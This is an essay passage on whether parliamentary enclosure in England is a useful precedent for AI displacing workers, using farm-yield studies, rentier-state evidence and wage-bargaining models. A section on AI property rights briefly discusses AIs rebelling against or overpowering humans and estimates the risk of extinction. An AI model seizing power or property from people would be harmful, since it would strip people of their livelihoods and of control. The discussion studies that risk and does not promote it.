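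Open farms earned £2.16 per acre before rent and taxes, of which the farmer kept £1.22. Enclosed farms earned £1.00, of which the farmer kept £0.24. Landlords of open land could therefore have more than doubled their rents without pushing tenants into a loss. Enclosure gave them the chance to raise rents, because nearly every Act cancelled existing leases.

After allowing for common rights, rainfall and warmth, Allen found no significant difference in efficiency between open and enclosed farms. He warns against concluding from the figures that open farms were better, because a farmer in an open village could graze sheep on the common, which didn't count in the farm's acreage. Average wheat yields were about 24.5 bushels an acre on the open farms and 22.5 on the enclosed ones, a difference small enough to be chance. He concluded that the main effect of enclosing open arable land was to move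 existing income from farmers to landowners.

Allen's calculations also count against a common argument for enclosure, that villagers overgrazed the commons until they were nearly worthless. Farmers would pay about six shillings more in rent for the right to graze one sheep on the common, so the grazing was still valuable. Young's figures on the profit from a sheep gave almost the same value.

None of the farms in Allen's sample stood on the heaviest clay, and he left out the few that were purely grassland, so he could not measure gains from better drainage or from converting cropland to permanent pasture. Young arranged much of his northern tour with landlords he met at the York races, so the farms were not chosen at random. Allen points out that Young believed in enclosure and would, if anything, have picked enclosed farms that did well. More seriously, Allen compared different farms at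 one date, so he could not see how enclosure changed a particular farm.

Allen's later work on the south Midlands found wheat yields only 1.9 per cent higher in enclosed parishes, while Turner's comparisons suggest a gain of about 25 per cent. Summerhill explains the difference by arguing that Allen was right about the Midlands but that the Midlands were not typical of England. This fits the evidence that gains depended on the soil and on how much enclosure had already taken place. The national study gives good reason to think that output rose, but its rent figures can't refute Allen, because rents would also rise if landlords were only taking a larger share. A bigger wheat crop doesn't prove that farming became more efficient either, since farmers may have used more labour or equipment to grow it.

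Allen suggests that landlords may have kept rents on open land low to win their tenants' cooperation. Tenant farmers decided together what to plant in the open fields, and they had little reason to adopt new crops if the landlord would take all the profit. Enclosure ended the village's control over planting, so landlords no longer needed the farmers' collective agreement. Allen offers this only as a conjecture, because Young recorded nothing about leases. If he is right, these farmers lost bargaining power and income at about the same time. But the open farms averaged almost 250 acres, so their tenants were employers, not the labourers whose position is in dispute.

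### Did growth require the losses?

Evidence from Sweden suggests that enclosure could raise output without such unequal results. *The Causal Effects of Enclosures on Production and Productivity* (Lazuka, Bengtsson and Svensson, 2023) examines farms in Scania, a grain-growing province in the south. Local vicars recorded the tithes they received each year, which rose and fell with each farm's harvest. The study uses these records from 1781 to 1865 for 438 farms that enclosed and 801 that did not.

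The study compared the change in output on each enclosed farm with the change over the same years on farms that had not enclosed or had not done so yet. Crop output was 39 per cent higher after ten years and 82 per cent higher after thirty, or about 2 per cent a year. Livestock output rose by 29 per cent in the first decade. Output relative to farm size also rose, by 20 per cent on average, so the growth did not come only from farming more land.

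This method follows the same farms, so permanent differences in soil or location can't explain the results. The estimates could still be wrong if farmers enclosed just when their harvests were about to improve for another reason. The main estimates show no sign of a separate trend before enclosure. The thirty-year figure is less certain than the ten-year one because the records cover fewer farms for that long.

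The most relevant difference between Scania and England is who owned the land. Peasant farmers or the Crown owned most Swedish land. According to Lazuka and colleagues, enclosure under the Swedish Acts mainly rearranged people's holdings, villagers shared the costs, and there was no large transfer of wealth between groups. But some landlords in Scania evicted tenants and enlarged their own estates. The study measures farm output, so it can't show how landless Swedes fared.

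The contrast nevertheless weakens the claim that English losses were the price of growth. Several of those losses came from the terms of enclosure, which Parliament could have changed. For example, the Upplebys of Barton-upon-Humber received 1,161 acres in exchange for their tithes, and the other landowners had to pay to fence that land. At Croston in Lancashire, two families of manorial lords received almost 600 of the 800 acres of common. The number of farmers there with less than five acres fell from 68 to 40, because many sold the plots they had received. Heldring and colleagues, writing for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, cite research finding that the number of small landowners fell by 21 per cent in enclosed Northamptonshire parishes and did not change in unenclosed ones.

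Giving cottagers larger plots or helping them pay for fencing would not have stopped neighbouring farmers from growing turnips. Large landowners had to start the process and pay much of the cost, so some redistribution in their favour may have been needed to persuade them to enclose at all. If so, the losses resulted from landowners' political power to block enclosure, and better farming did not require them.

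### Where people went

The growth case is stronger if those who lost land or grazing found better work elsewhere. A labourer who could get a job in a mill had a new outside option, something to live on if he refused the local farmer's terms. Heldring and colleagues find that the share of adult men working in manufacturing in 1831 was 1 to 1.4 percentage points higher in enclosed parishes, compared with an average share of 3 per cent. Enclosed parishes were also slightly more likely to have a textile mill. Both increases are roughly a third or more of the average, but very few rural men worked in manufacturing, with or without enclosure.

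The other possibility is that people moved away. The study uses the 1851 census to compare where people were born with where they lived, and identifies the parishes that sent the largest share of their migrants to Lancashire, Cheshire and the West Riding of Yorkshire. About 5 per cent of all parishes were in this group, and a parish enclosed by Act was 3 percentage points more likely to be in it. The study describes this as higher out-migration, but the comparison shows where migrants went rather than whether more people left. An earlier draft by Heldring and colleagues, from January 2021, also reported lower population density in enclosed parishes, which would be easier to explain if more people had left.

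Much of the pattern comes from geography. Most migrants moved only a short distance, and parliamentary enclosure was common in the Midlands and the north, near the growing industrial towns. Allen found that few labourers moved from the south Midlands to the northern factories. Migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing, even among those who went north.

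This is a problem for the growth case. If labourers mostly stayed, as Chambers argued, they depended on the farms that enclosure had enlarged. If many left, they may have found something better or been unable to keep living at home, and a census of birthplaces can't show which. Evidence that those who moved earned more would help, but the migration figures don't include wages.

### From output to labourers' lives

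More wheat would have benefited people without land if it made bread cheaper or raised the demand for their work, but yields per acre don't measure either effect. The inequality figures leave out most labourers because they cover only people who owned or farmed a plot. If a landless family lost the use of a common, the Gini coefficient would not change. The growth case therefore depends on what happened to real wages and regular employment, and on whether any gain was large enough to replace the milk and fuel that some families had lost.

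Anyone who sees enclosure as growth with losers also has to explain why greater inequality in land did not become greater inequality in power. Owning more land did not automatically give a landowner more control over labourers, particularly if several farmers were competing to hire them. But at Merton, where enclosure left only a handful of farmers, a labourer who quarrelled with one of them had few others to ask for work, and the same farmers had a say in his family's poor relief. Manufacturing was growing, but it employed only 3 or 4 in every 100 men nearby, so for most rural labourers it was a poor substitute for a choice of farms.

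## The case that enclosure says little about AI

At Merton a labourer had only a handful of farmers to work for, but those farmers needed labourers to bring in the harvest. Some of the people most worried about AI therefore think enclosure understates the danger, since advanced AI could leave employers and governments with little need for most people's work.

Other critics think the comparison with enclosure overstates the danger from AI. Adults in rich democracies can vote, many own a home or have a pension, and welfare states support people who lose their jobs. A cottager in 1790 had little to fall back on except parish relief.

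### When nobody needs the workers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare artificial general intelligence (AGI) to coal and oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine. They use AGI to mean AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A plough makes a farm worker more productive, so whoever profits from the work has a reason to keep the worker fit and trained, whereas an oil well earns money with very few workers. Drago and Laine expect AGI to resemble the well because it will take enormous capital to build, a few companies and states will probably control it, and the people who profit from it will not depend on the population for revenue.

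According to Drago and Laine, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power through votes or revolt. AGI would remove the first reason, and people without money would find it harder to pose that threat. Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human, and most parents would probably want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that a state with no use for educated workers has no economic reason to fund schools. Voters could still give the state a political reason to fund them.

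Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, makes a similar argument about elites, while stressing that it describes an unlikely worst case. If elites no longer needed workers or soldiers, they would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is the devastation of indigenous societies by colonialism. A milder one is Japan's samurai, whose skill with the sword lost its value once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. In one respect the samurai are a better comparison for AI than English labourers are, because people stopped needing the samurai's skill.

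Enclosure does, however, test how much that need protects people. Farmers needed labourers throughout the period. During the wars with France the government also needed soldiers and taxpayers, yet Parliament passed its second great burst of enclosure Acts in those years. Employers wanted labourers alive and at work, but this gave them no reason to let labourers keep their cows. Bishton and Billingsley wanted the commons enclosed partly because they expected enclosure to get more work out of labourers.

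This is compatible with what Kulveit and colleagues claim. They accept that governments have seized property and revoked rights while still relying on people. They argue only that this reliance gave people some influence, and that societies which failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. English labourers had roughly this minimum of influence and provision, which parish relief helped to maintain. Advanced AI could remove it, and enclosure isn't evidence of what would happen then.

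AI that does work better than people would remove one motive for taking things from them, because nobody would gain by forcing them to do that work. But a company with no employees might still want people's land and electricity.

### Rentier states as a precedent

Kulveit and colleagues, like Drago and Laine, prefer a different precedent, the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource. Kulveit and colleagues start from the historian Charles Tilly's argument that European states became more responsive to their people because they relied on them. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. A government with oil income has less reason to invest in education, and it can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

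In a rentier state, the government itself needs its people less. Enclosure is not a precedent for this, because it changed labourers' position relative to farmers, while the British government relied on its taxpayers as much as before.

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil. Countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with a capable and mostly honest civil service, long before it found oil. Its national oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

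Botswana is a harder test, because it was poor and had been independent for only a year when prospectors found its first big diamond deposit in 1967. It has held regular multiparty elections ever since, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed since independence. So Norway's success doesn't depend entirely on having been rich or having had decades to prepare. But Botswana also had an elected government before it had diamond revenue, which fits Masi and Ricciuti's finding.

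The figures in *The Intelligence Curse* also show that resource income alone does not determine how a government treats people. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway, and mining about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Norwegians are among the richest people in the world, while nearly three-quarters of Congolese lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, after long periods of war and authoritarian rule. Drago and Laine nevertheless suggest that we will know the intelligence curse is taking hold when rich countries' revenue starts to look like that of resource states. Corporate taxes make up about 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average developed country. A rise to 30 per cent would show that governments relied more on companies for revenue, but not that citizens had lost power.

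Autocracies differ as well. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by arguing that rulers who feared a revolt spent money on the population. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could spot most threats early and put down revolts with cheap autonomous drones. A ruler who had bought people off could also go back to repression.

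Today's democracies can take some hope from the exceptions because they, like Norway when it found oil, already have working institutions. Norway, however, still gets about 70 per cent of its state revenue from other sources, and Norwegians still staff its ministries, schools and army. It shows that a democracy can survive a large income from oil, but no oil state has shown whether democracy survives when the government can do almost entirely without its citizens.

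Rentier states are therefore better evidence than enclosure about what governments do when they need people less, but they offer little evidence about workers and employers. In many rentier states, ordinary people never had much leverage to lose, whereas at least some English commoners had a degree of independence and lost it.

A broader doubt applies to both precedents. In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit (2026) argues that most economic models of a world with AGI are useless or misleading because they change a few numbers and leave the structure of society as it is. Kulveit thinks people who rely on these models should admit that they don't know. The argument is about economic models, but historical comparisons have the same weakness. Humans did nearly all the work and all the governing in eighteenth-century England, and they still do in Norway. If AI changes that,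 history becomes weaker evidence for both reassurance and alarm.

### Votes, pensions and welfare states

The less alarmed view is that people today would enter the AI transition with protections that commoners lacked. When the cottagers of Raunds petitioned Parliament against enclosure in 1797, few of them could have voted in parliamentary elections. A modern government that let millions of people fall into poverty would have to face them at the next election. Even if wages collapsed, many people would still have income from shares, rent or state benefits.

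Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this in their account of relative disempowerment, but they doubt the protections would last. Elections might continue while ministers relied on AI systems to recommend and draft laws. A government that no longer depended on its citizens' taxes and work would also lose less by restricting their rights.

Carvalho's history of the welfare state supports this worry. In Carvalho's account, industrialisation destroyed older ways of life and brought a threat of socialist revolution, and all the advanced economies built welfare states to prevent that revolution. If this is right, the safety net that sets modern workers apart from English labourers exists partly because governments feared that earlier workers would revolt. Voters can defend it without threatening revolution, but only while their votes decide what governments do.

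### Would anyone dare to take people's property?

Private property might be safer, because it can be protected whether or not its owners are useful. *The case for AI property rights* (Assadi, 2026) argues that AIs should be able to earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose by rebelling. (*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes a related proposal, in which AIs would run companies owned by identifiable humans.) Assadi also thinks that once human labour is worthless, people could live as "pure rentiers" on their land and investments, and AIs would have good reason to leave them alone.

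Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and could easily win a war, so they could divide Alaska's wealth among themselves. Goodwill is part of why they don't, but Assadi thinks the larger reason is that every other owner would realise they might be next. People would stop investing and working for property they might lose, and the damage to the economy would far exceed the value of what was seized.

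In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 episode of the AXRP podcast, Assadi supports this with Soviet Russia's attempt to abolish most private property after 1917. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so these figures can't show how much of the collapse the seizures caused.

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that AIs could draw a clear line between those that still did useful work, which would keep their property, and humans, who did none and would lose theirs. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs will expect newer models to make them obsolete, so they would not want to establish that the useless can lose everything. His argument depends on there being many AIs of different abilities that join the economy gradually. A single AI that could overpower everyone would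 not need anyone's trust. Assadi thinks a sudden leap to such an AI is unlikely, but he still puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at about 5 to 10 per cent even if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

Enclosure is a problem for the argument because it dispossessed a great many people while strengthening property rights. Heldring and colleagues accurately describe parliamentary enclosure as a mechanism that created modern individual property rights, and the University of Oxford case study, also accurately, describes it as the legal mechanism that expropriated the commons. A landowner with 300 acres who saw a cottager lose her grazing had little reason to fear that he would be next, because he had a title to his land and Parliament weighed consent by the value of people's property. The cottager's loss also gave him fuller control of his own fields, so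 he could invest with more confidence. Harvests grew, and nothing like the Russian collapse followed.

Parliament in effect protected claims that people could prove, but not claims that rested on habit. Owners whose claims were safe did not identify with the people whose claims were not. Assadi notes that the British colonisation of Tasmania, the closest thing to total expropriation, involved two peoples with no shared legal system. But English cottagers lived under the same law as their landlords, and that law ended their grazing.

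Assadi could answer that most modern property is safe, since official registers record who owns a house and pension funds hold shares with clear legal title. This is a good answer to the threat of outright seizure. However, many small owners in England also had good titles, and some sold up because they could not pay for fencing. Similarly, if a government taxed land according to what a data-centre company would pay for it, a homeowner with a valid title might have to sell because she could not afford the tax.

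Many people also depend on things they do not own. An employer can usually end a job, and a legislature can cut a benefit or a state pension by an ordinary vote. Like customary grazing, these can be worth more to a family than anything it owns, and someone else can legally end them.

Assadi accepts that taking part of what people have can make economic sense. On AXRP, Assadi gives the example of Thomas Jefferson's policy towards Native Americans. Jefferson wanted them to take up modern farming, which would need perhaps a tenth of their land, and to hand over most of the rest in return for ploughs and training. Assadi calls this a "semi-coerced sale" and thinks it was economically rational, without claiming it was just. It closely resembles enclosure, in which people gave up the use of a wide area in exchange for a small private plot, on terms they had little power to refuse. Assadi may well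 be right that nobody would seize everything, but people could still lose a great deal.

### Whether enclosure counts as a technology

Enclosure was a change in the law, whereas AI is a technology. The farm technology that most resembled AI was the threshing machine, which, unlike an enclosure Act, did work that labourers had done by hand. Someone who wants to know how a new technology affects workers might reasonably study machines like that instead of enclosure.

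One reply is that enclosure allowed farmers to use new technology that open-field rules had held back. *Enclosures In The Eighteenth Century*, a local history, describes rotations that alternated corn with fodder crops. The fodder fed animals, whose manure made poorer soil worth farming. This gave landowners in places such as north-west Norfolk, with its light soils, especially strong reasons to enclose. When corn and livestock prices rose in the later eighteenth century, owners found it worth paying for an Act even where the new methods would bring smaller gains.

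The timing of enclosure fits rising food prices better than it fits new farming methods. English farmers had grown turnips and clover since the seventeenth century, but the great waves of enclosure Acts came after 1760, when food was getting more expensive. Much of the Midland land enclosed in the first wave was converted to pasture, a change that owed little to the new crops.

Crops and prices gave English landowners a reason to enclose, and politics decided whether they could and on what terms. Crops and prices don't explain why some parishes enclosed by Act and similar ones did not. The difference seems to have depended partly on which MPs judged their petitions. Better farming also didn't determine who gained. Farmers in Scania raised their output under laws that mostly rearranged people's holdings.

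Enclosure is a weaker precedent for one part of the gradual disempowerment argument, the claim that competition will push people aside, because open-field villages did not generally disappear through competition. Hardwicke kept its common fields beside enclosed Childersley, and the tenants of Allen's open farms did not earn less than those of enclosed farms. Parliamentary enclosure happened when enough owners decided to petition for it.

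A political cause makes enclosure more relevant to the narrower question of who gets compensated when a more productive system makes older claims inconvenient. Governments will face versions of this question when they decide how to tax AI profits, who gets scarce land and electricity, and what to pay people whose skills have lost their value. Enclosure was also a conflict between groups of people, so it fits Carvalho's worry about the humans who control AI better than fears of AI systems turning on humanity. Under enclosure, the people who needed fairer terms had almost no say in writing them, which is one of the clearest differences from a modern democracy.

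In the table below, "understates" marks a difference that makes advanced AI look more dangerous than enclosure was, and "overstates" marks one that makes AI look less dangerous.

| Difference | England, about 1750–1830 | Advanced AI | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need for workers | Farmers still had to hire people | Employers might need very few people | Enclosure understates the danger |
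| Need for citizens | The government relied on its people for taxes and soldiers | Governments could tax AI profits and automate their forces | Enclosure understates the danger |
| Places to go | Other parishes, towns and some factory work | AI could affect most occupations at once | Enclosure understates the danger |
| How the change spreads | Landowners had to petition, usually for one parish at a time | Firms and governments copy their rivals without a vote | Enclosure understates the danger |
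| Motive for making people dependent | Employers wanted more work from commoners | Employers gain nothing from forcing people to do work that machines do better | Enclosure overstates the danger |
| Votes | Few labourers had one | Most adults in democracies have one | Enclosure overstates the danger, as long as elections still constrain governments |
| Property | Many commoners had only custom or a tiny plot | Many people have recorded titles to homes and pensions | Enclosure overstates the danger for owners, but not for people who live on wages or benefits |
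| Support for the poor | Local farmers paid much of the cost and could cut relief | National governments pay for it and voters can defend it | Enclosure overstates the danger at first, but may understate it if governments stop needing their citizens |

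## How bargaining power can fall while the wage holds

If labourers who lost the commons found it harder to refuse bad terms, farmers should have been able to pay them less straight away. Anyone who thinks labourers lost bargaining power before they lost pay has to explain why farmers waited. In one simple economic model, enclosure cuts wages at once. In another, the wage can stay the same while the worker becomes far more dependent on the employer, but only if other things change at the right time, so the explanation would have to include those changes.

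### When the wage falls at once

The economist Martin Weitzman published the first model in 1974. He assumed that nobody could keep newcomers off common land, so the people working it shared its output equally. Each earned the average product, which is total output divided by the number of workers. A private owner instead hires people only until the last one adds as much as his wage, so workers earn the marginal product, which is the output that one more worker adds. *The distributive impact of privatization*, a text from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explains that the marginal product is lower than the average product whenever each extra worker on the land adds less than the one before.

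In a hypothetical district of 15 workers, the land produces 20L − L² when L of them work it. The other x workers have jobs elsewhere, where the marginal product, and so the wage, is 14 − x. Under free access, people move onto the land until its average product, 20 − L, equals the wage elsewhere. This happens when 10.5 workers are on the land (one splits his time), and everyone earns 9.5.

A private owner bases hiring on the marginal product, 20 − 2L, and keeps only 7 workers. The others look for jobs elsewhere, which pushes the wage down to 6. In the last column of the table, enclosure also doubles the land's output for any given number of workers.

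| | Free access | Private ownership | Private ownership, land twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers on the land | 10.5 | 7 | 8.2 |
| Average product on the land | 9.5 | 13 | 23.6 |
| Marginal product on the land | −1 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Wage | 9.5 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Earnings of all workers | 142.5 | 90 | 108 |
| Landowner's rent | 0 | 49 | 134.5 |
| Profit of other employers | 10.1 | 32 | 23.1 |
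| Total output | 152.6 | 171 | 265.6 |

Output rises because the common was overcrowded. But the wage falls for everyone, including people who had never worked on it, since they now compete with those who left. Even doubling the land's productivity leaves the wage 24 per cent lower than under free access. In this example, no increase in productivity could restore the wage, because an owner never hires more than 10 workers, since each additional worker would reduce the harvest.

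Workers could still be better off if they received some of the gains. FAO quotes Weitzman's remark that people without property have good reason to oppose such changes unless they get a "specific kickback". Here the workers would need 52.5 to make up their loss. That is more than the landowner's whole rent, so the other employers, who enclosed nothing but now pay less for labour, would have to contribute too.

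Cohen and Weitzman (1975), in *A Marxian Model of Enclosures*, applied this reasoning to England. They proved that if farming methods stay the same, workers always earn less under private ownership than on land open to all. In their example of two villages and five workers, output per head rises from 6 to 6.5 while each worker's earnings fall from 6 to 4. They were mainly explaining enclosure between about 1450 and 1750, and thought many later Acts only formalized changes that had already happened.

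If this model describes parliamentary enclosure, labourers lost their alternative to wage work and part of their wage in the same season, so their bargaining power did not fall before their wages did.

### How much better farming would have to get

The result depends on two assumptions that fit England poorly: that enclosure leaves farming methods unchanged, and that anybody could use the common. *Free Access versus Private Property in a Resource* (de Meza and Gould, 1987) showed that in several cases everyone who loses free access can end up better off, even without compensation.

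Baker and Conning (2025), in *A Model of Enclosures*, calculate how much enclosure must raise productivity for workers to gain. In their model, workers on open land keep everything they produce. Once all the land is private, they receive only a fraction of output, α, and the owners take the rest as rent. Workers therefore gain only if enclosure multiplies output by more than 1/α. Baker and Conning draw their charts with α at two-thirds, so productivity has to rise by more than half. The 45 per cent gain in wheat yields that Heldring and colleagues estimated for some parishes would not quite have been enough. But α is an assumption, and wheat yields are only a rough guide to productivity.

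Enclosure affects wages differently if commoners control who may use the land, as English villages did with stints and rules about who held rights. Baker and Conning find that the better commoners control entry, the smaller the improvement needed for wages to rise, and with complete control any improvement raises them. People without rights were already excluded from such a common, so closing it does not send them looking for work. Families with rights lose their grazing, but wages need not fall. This is one way a household could become more dependent on wages without any change in its pay, though it applies only to families that had rights to lose.

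Baker and Conning also use the model to ask when enclosure is worthwhile for society as a whole. Where land is scarce and better methods would add a great deal, owners enclose and total output rises by more than the cost. Where land is plentiful and the gains are small, nobody encloses, which is also the best result. Private decisions can go wrong in two ways:

- **Excessive enclosure.** If land is scarce but the gains are small, an owner may enclose just to collect rent that other people had been enjoying. Each enclosure pushes people off the land and lowers wages, which makes the next one more profitable. The result can be a race to enclose, even where fencing makes the land less productive.
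- **Blocked enclosure.** If the gains are large, owners may still hold back, because they have to pay high wages to draw people away from free land and so keep too little of the gain.

In contested cases, where landlords and tenants both have a claim to the land's income, the outcome also depends on how much compensation the landlord must pay. Baker and Conning treat this as a measure of political strength. If landlords gain influence over the state and compensation falls, some previously unprofitable enclosures become profitable. This means more wasteful enclosure on well-run commons, but it can also allow enclosures that raise output on open land where large improvements were possible. In both cases, weak political voice precedes the loss of land, which is the reverse of the order in the warning about AI.

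### A bargain in which the wage stays at 9

Workers in Weitzman's model never bargain, because they all take the going wage. The second model has one worker and one employer who negotiate. The worker produces p. If they can't agree, the worker lives on the outside option, d. The difference, p − d, is what the two of them gain by agreeing, and the worker gets a share b of it:

wage = d + b(p − d)

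Suppose a labourer produces 12 for his employer and could live on 6 without the job, from a cow, free fuel and odd jobs. If he gets that 6 plus half of the difference, his wage is 6 + 0.5 × (12 − 6) = 9. Then the parish encloses its land. Better farming raises his product to 16, but without the cow he would have only 2 to live on if he left the job. His wage is now 2 + 0.5 × (16 − 2), which is still 9.

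A historian reading the farmer's accounts would see the same wage, but the labourer's share of what he produces has fallen from 75 to 56 per cent. If he had kept the cow, his wage would have risen to 11. Losing his job would now cost him 7 instead of 3.

The wage minus the outside option is the cost of dismissal, which economists also call the employment rent. CORE Econ's *The firm and its employees*, a chapter of a free economics textbook, explains that employers have power over employees because "the employee has something to lose". The economist Michal Kalecki argued in 1943 that this power goes well beyond pay. In a passage Petach quotes, he wrote that under permanent full employment, dismissal "would cease to play its role as a disciplinary measure" and the boss's social position would suffer. Kalecki thought this was why employers opposed full employment.

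Schor and Bowles (1987), in *Employment Rents and the Incidence of Strikes*, estimated the cost of job loss in the United States from 1955 to 1983. This cost explained a large part of the variation in strikes, much more than the unemployment rate did. So the cost of job loss is related to how workers behave, at least in an industrial economy with unions.

But the cost of dismissal shows dependence only when we look at it together with the wage and the outside option. A labourer who produced 20 and still had his cow would earn 13, and losing his job would also cost him 7, though he would be much better off.

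The farmer also has more to lose after enclosure if the two fail to agree, because he now makes 7 from the labourer's work instead of 3. In this model, that increase is why the wage holds. The labourer's loss is still more serious, since a dismissed labourer has to live on 2, while a farmer with ten men loses the profit on one of them. But if the farmer could easily replace the labourer, he would lose very little by refusing a deal, and the model predicts that he would then pay less.

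### How likely that bargain is

The wage stayed at 9 because the numbers were chosen to keep it there. With an even split, the labourer's product had to rise by as much as his outside option fell. If workers get a smaller share, the rise has to be much larger. Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, in *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), reviewed studies of how far pay rises when a firm becomes more productive, and set the worker's share at 0.1. At that share, the labourer's wage would fall from 6.6 to 3.4 after enclosure. To prevent this, his product would have to rise from 12 to 48.

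The main finding of Jäger and colleagues raises a different doubt about whether pay depends on the outside option at all. They studied four reforms in Austria between 1976 and 2001 that raised unemployment benefits for some workers but not others. Higher benefits give a worker more to live on if he leaves, so the standard version of the bargaining formula predicts that his wage will rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefits. The actual increase was less than one cent, and the researchers could rule out anything above three. Pay did not respond even among low-paid workers or those likely to be unemployed for a long time.

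This makes it more believable that a labourer could lose his cow and keep his wage. But it also weakens the idea that the cow had been holding his wage up, and so that his pay would have to fall later. Jäger and colleagues suggest that workers may instead bargain with other job offers or by dragging out the negotiation. If workers bargain mainly with other offers, a second farmer looking for men would have helped a labourer's pay more than a cow did, and the shrinking number of farms at Merton threatened wages more than the loss of its common.

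Austria differs greatly from an English village in 1800. Its workers have industry-wide minimum wages, and the reforms raised their benefits, whereas enclosure took a livelihood away from people who were already poor. Dependence can also affect how much people work rather than what they are paid. Billingsley complained that men with a cow took days off, not that they asked for too much money. Once a man had no animals to look after, a farmer could get much more work from him at the same daily rate.

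### What else can delay a fall in pay

Custom can keep a price steady long after the balance of power has changed. Cohen and Weitzman describe medieval lords who collected much the same payments for generations, although the land could have earned them more. They quote a historian who found that even in the eighteenth century, many old landed families revalued their estates only once a generation and did not raise rents just because grain was expensive. A farmer might also keep paying the usual wage out of custom, but custom gives the labourer no way to defend that wage if the farmer decides to cut it.

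A subsidy can hide a fall in the wage an employer pays. Suppose the parish pays 2 to every labourer who has a job, which gives the two sides in the bargaining model 2 more to divide. The labourer's income rises from 9 to 10, but the farmer pays only 8 of it. Family income records would show an improvement even though the farmer's accounts showed a wage cut at the ratepayers' expense. Relief for people without work strengthens their bargaining position, because it gives them something to live on if they refuse a job. The effect of the Old Poor Law on bargaining therefore depended heavily on who could get relief and on what terms.

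Rising demand can also hold wages up, since it makes each worker's output more valuable. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives a modern example, modelling AI that makes workers more productive as well as replacing some of them. In this model, ten per cent more AI equipment raises wages by 0.35 per cent and output by 1.38 per cent, so labour's share of income falls by about 1 per cent.

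This protection lasts only as long as the demand does. If the price of grain drops and the labourer's product falls from 16 back to 12, his wage falls to 7. A labourer with the same product in a parish that still had its common would earn 9. Dependence would therefore start to affect the first labourer's pay in the first bad year.

### What the records should show

If bargaining power fell before pay, wages in newly enclosed parishes should have kept up for some years with wages in similar parishes that were still open. During those years labourers should have refused work less often, taken fewer days off, changed employers less often and quarrelled less with their employers. When demand for labour later dropped, their wages should have fallen further than wages elsewhere. These effects should have been most noticeable where many labourers had used the common and few farmers were hiring.

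Weitzman's model predicts that wages fell within a year or two of an enclosure Act, even for labourers who had never kept an animal. If growth made up for the losses, wages should have risen by more than the lost milk and fuel were worth, and labourers should have been as ready as before to leave a bad employer.

Labour's share of output is a poor way to choose between these accounts, because it can fall in all of them. In Baker and Conning's model, it drops from all of output to two-thirds when open land becomes private, even if enclosure makes every worker richer. Spending on poor relief is also ambiguous. A parish might spend more because farmers had cut wages, or because families whose wages had not changed no longer had a cow.

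### When the employer has a substitute

The bargaining model carries over to AI quite easily. For an accountant, for example, the worker's product is what she produces with the help of AI tools. Her outside option is the pay she could expect in other jobs, along with savings and benefits. Her share of the gain depends on things like union membership, which Kasy fears employers could reduce by using AI to screen applicants.

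Enclosure changed what the worker could fall back on. AI also gives the employer something to fall back on. If software could do the accountant's whole job, the employer would still have her product without her, minus the price of the software. This fallback reduces what the two of them gain by agreeing:

wage = d + b(p − employer's fallback − d)

The table applies this to the earlier example, again with an even split. The last column shows the employer's loss if the worker leaves, which an even split makes equal to the worker's cost of dismissal.

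| Situation | Worker's product | Outside option | Employer's fallback | Wage | Loss to each side if they part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before enclosure | 12 | 6 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| After enclosure | 16 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| AI could do the job for 12 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| AI could do the job for 8 | 16 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| AI could do the job for 8, and other jobs pay less | 16 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

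When the software costs 12, the wage is still 9 and the worker loses no more by being dismissed than she did before enclosure. But she produces a third more than before and gets none of the increase, because the price of the software now determines how much she can ask for. Neither the wage nor the loss from dismissal shows this change. Her pay could hold up for a while, but it falls as the software gets cheaper, however productive she is.

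Workers can lose bargaining power even if their employer never buys the software. Leduc and Liu (2023), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built a model of the US economy in which a firm with an unfilled job can either hire someone or automate the work. Because it can automate, the firm loses less by leaving the job unfilled, so workers win smaller pay rises even where the firm doesn't automate. Leduc and Liu also compared American industries over two decades and found that when computing equipment became cheaper, the industries most exposed to automation had more vacancies and lower unemployment than others, but their real wages fell more. In this case, the weaker bargaining position affected pay straight away.

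Workers who do something the machine can't are in a better position. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can replace workers with machines. In the model, a person with exactly the same abilities as the AI is worth the price of one machine, but someone who is worse than the AI at one thing and better at another can earn more. The accountant's wage could hold up as long as her judgement adds enough to what the software does alone.

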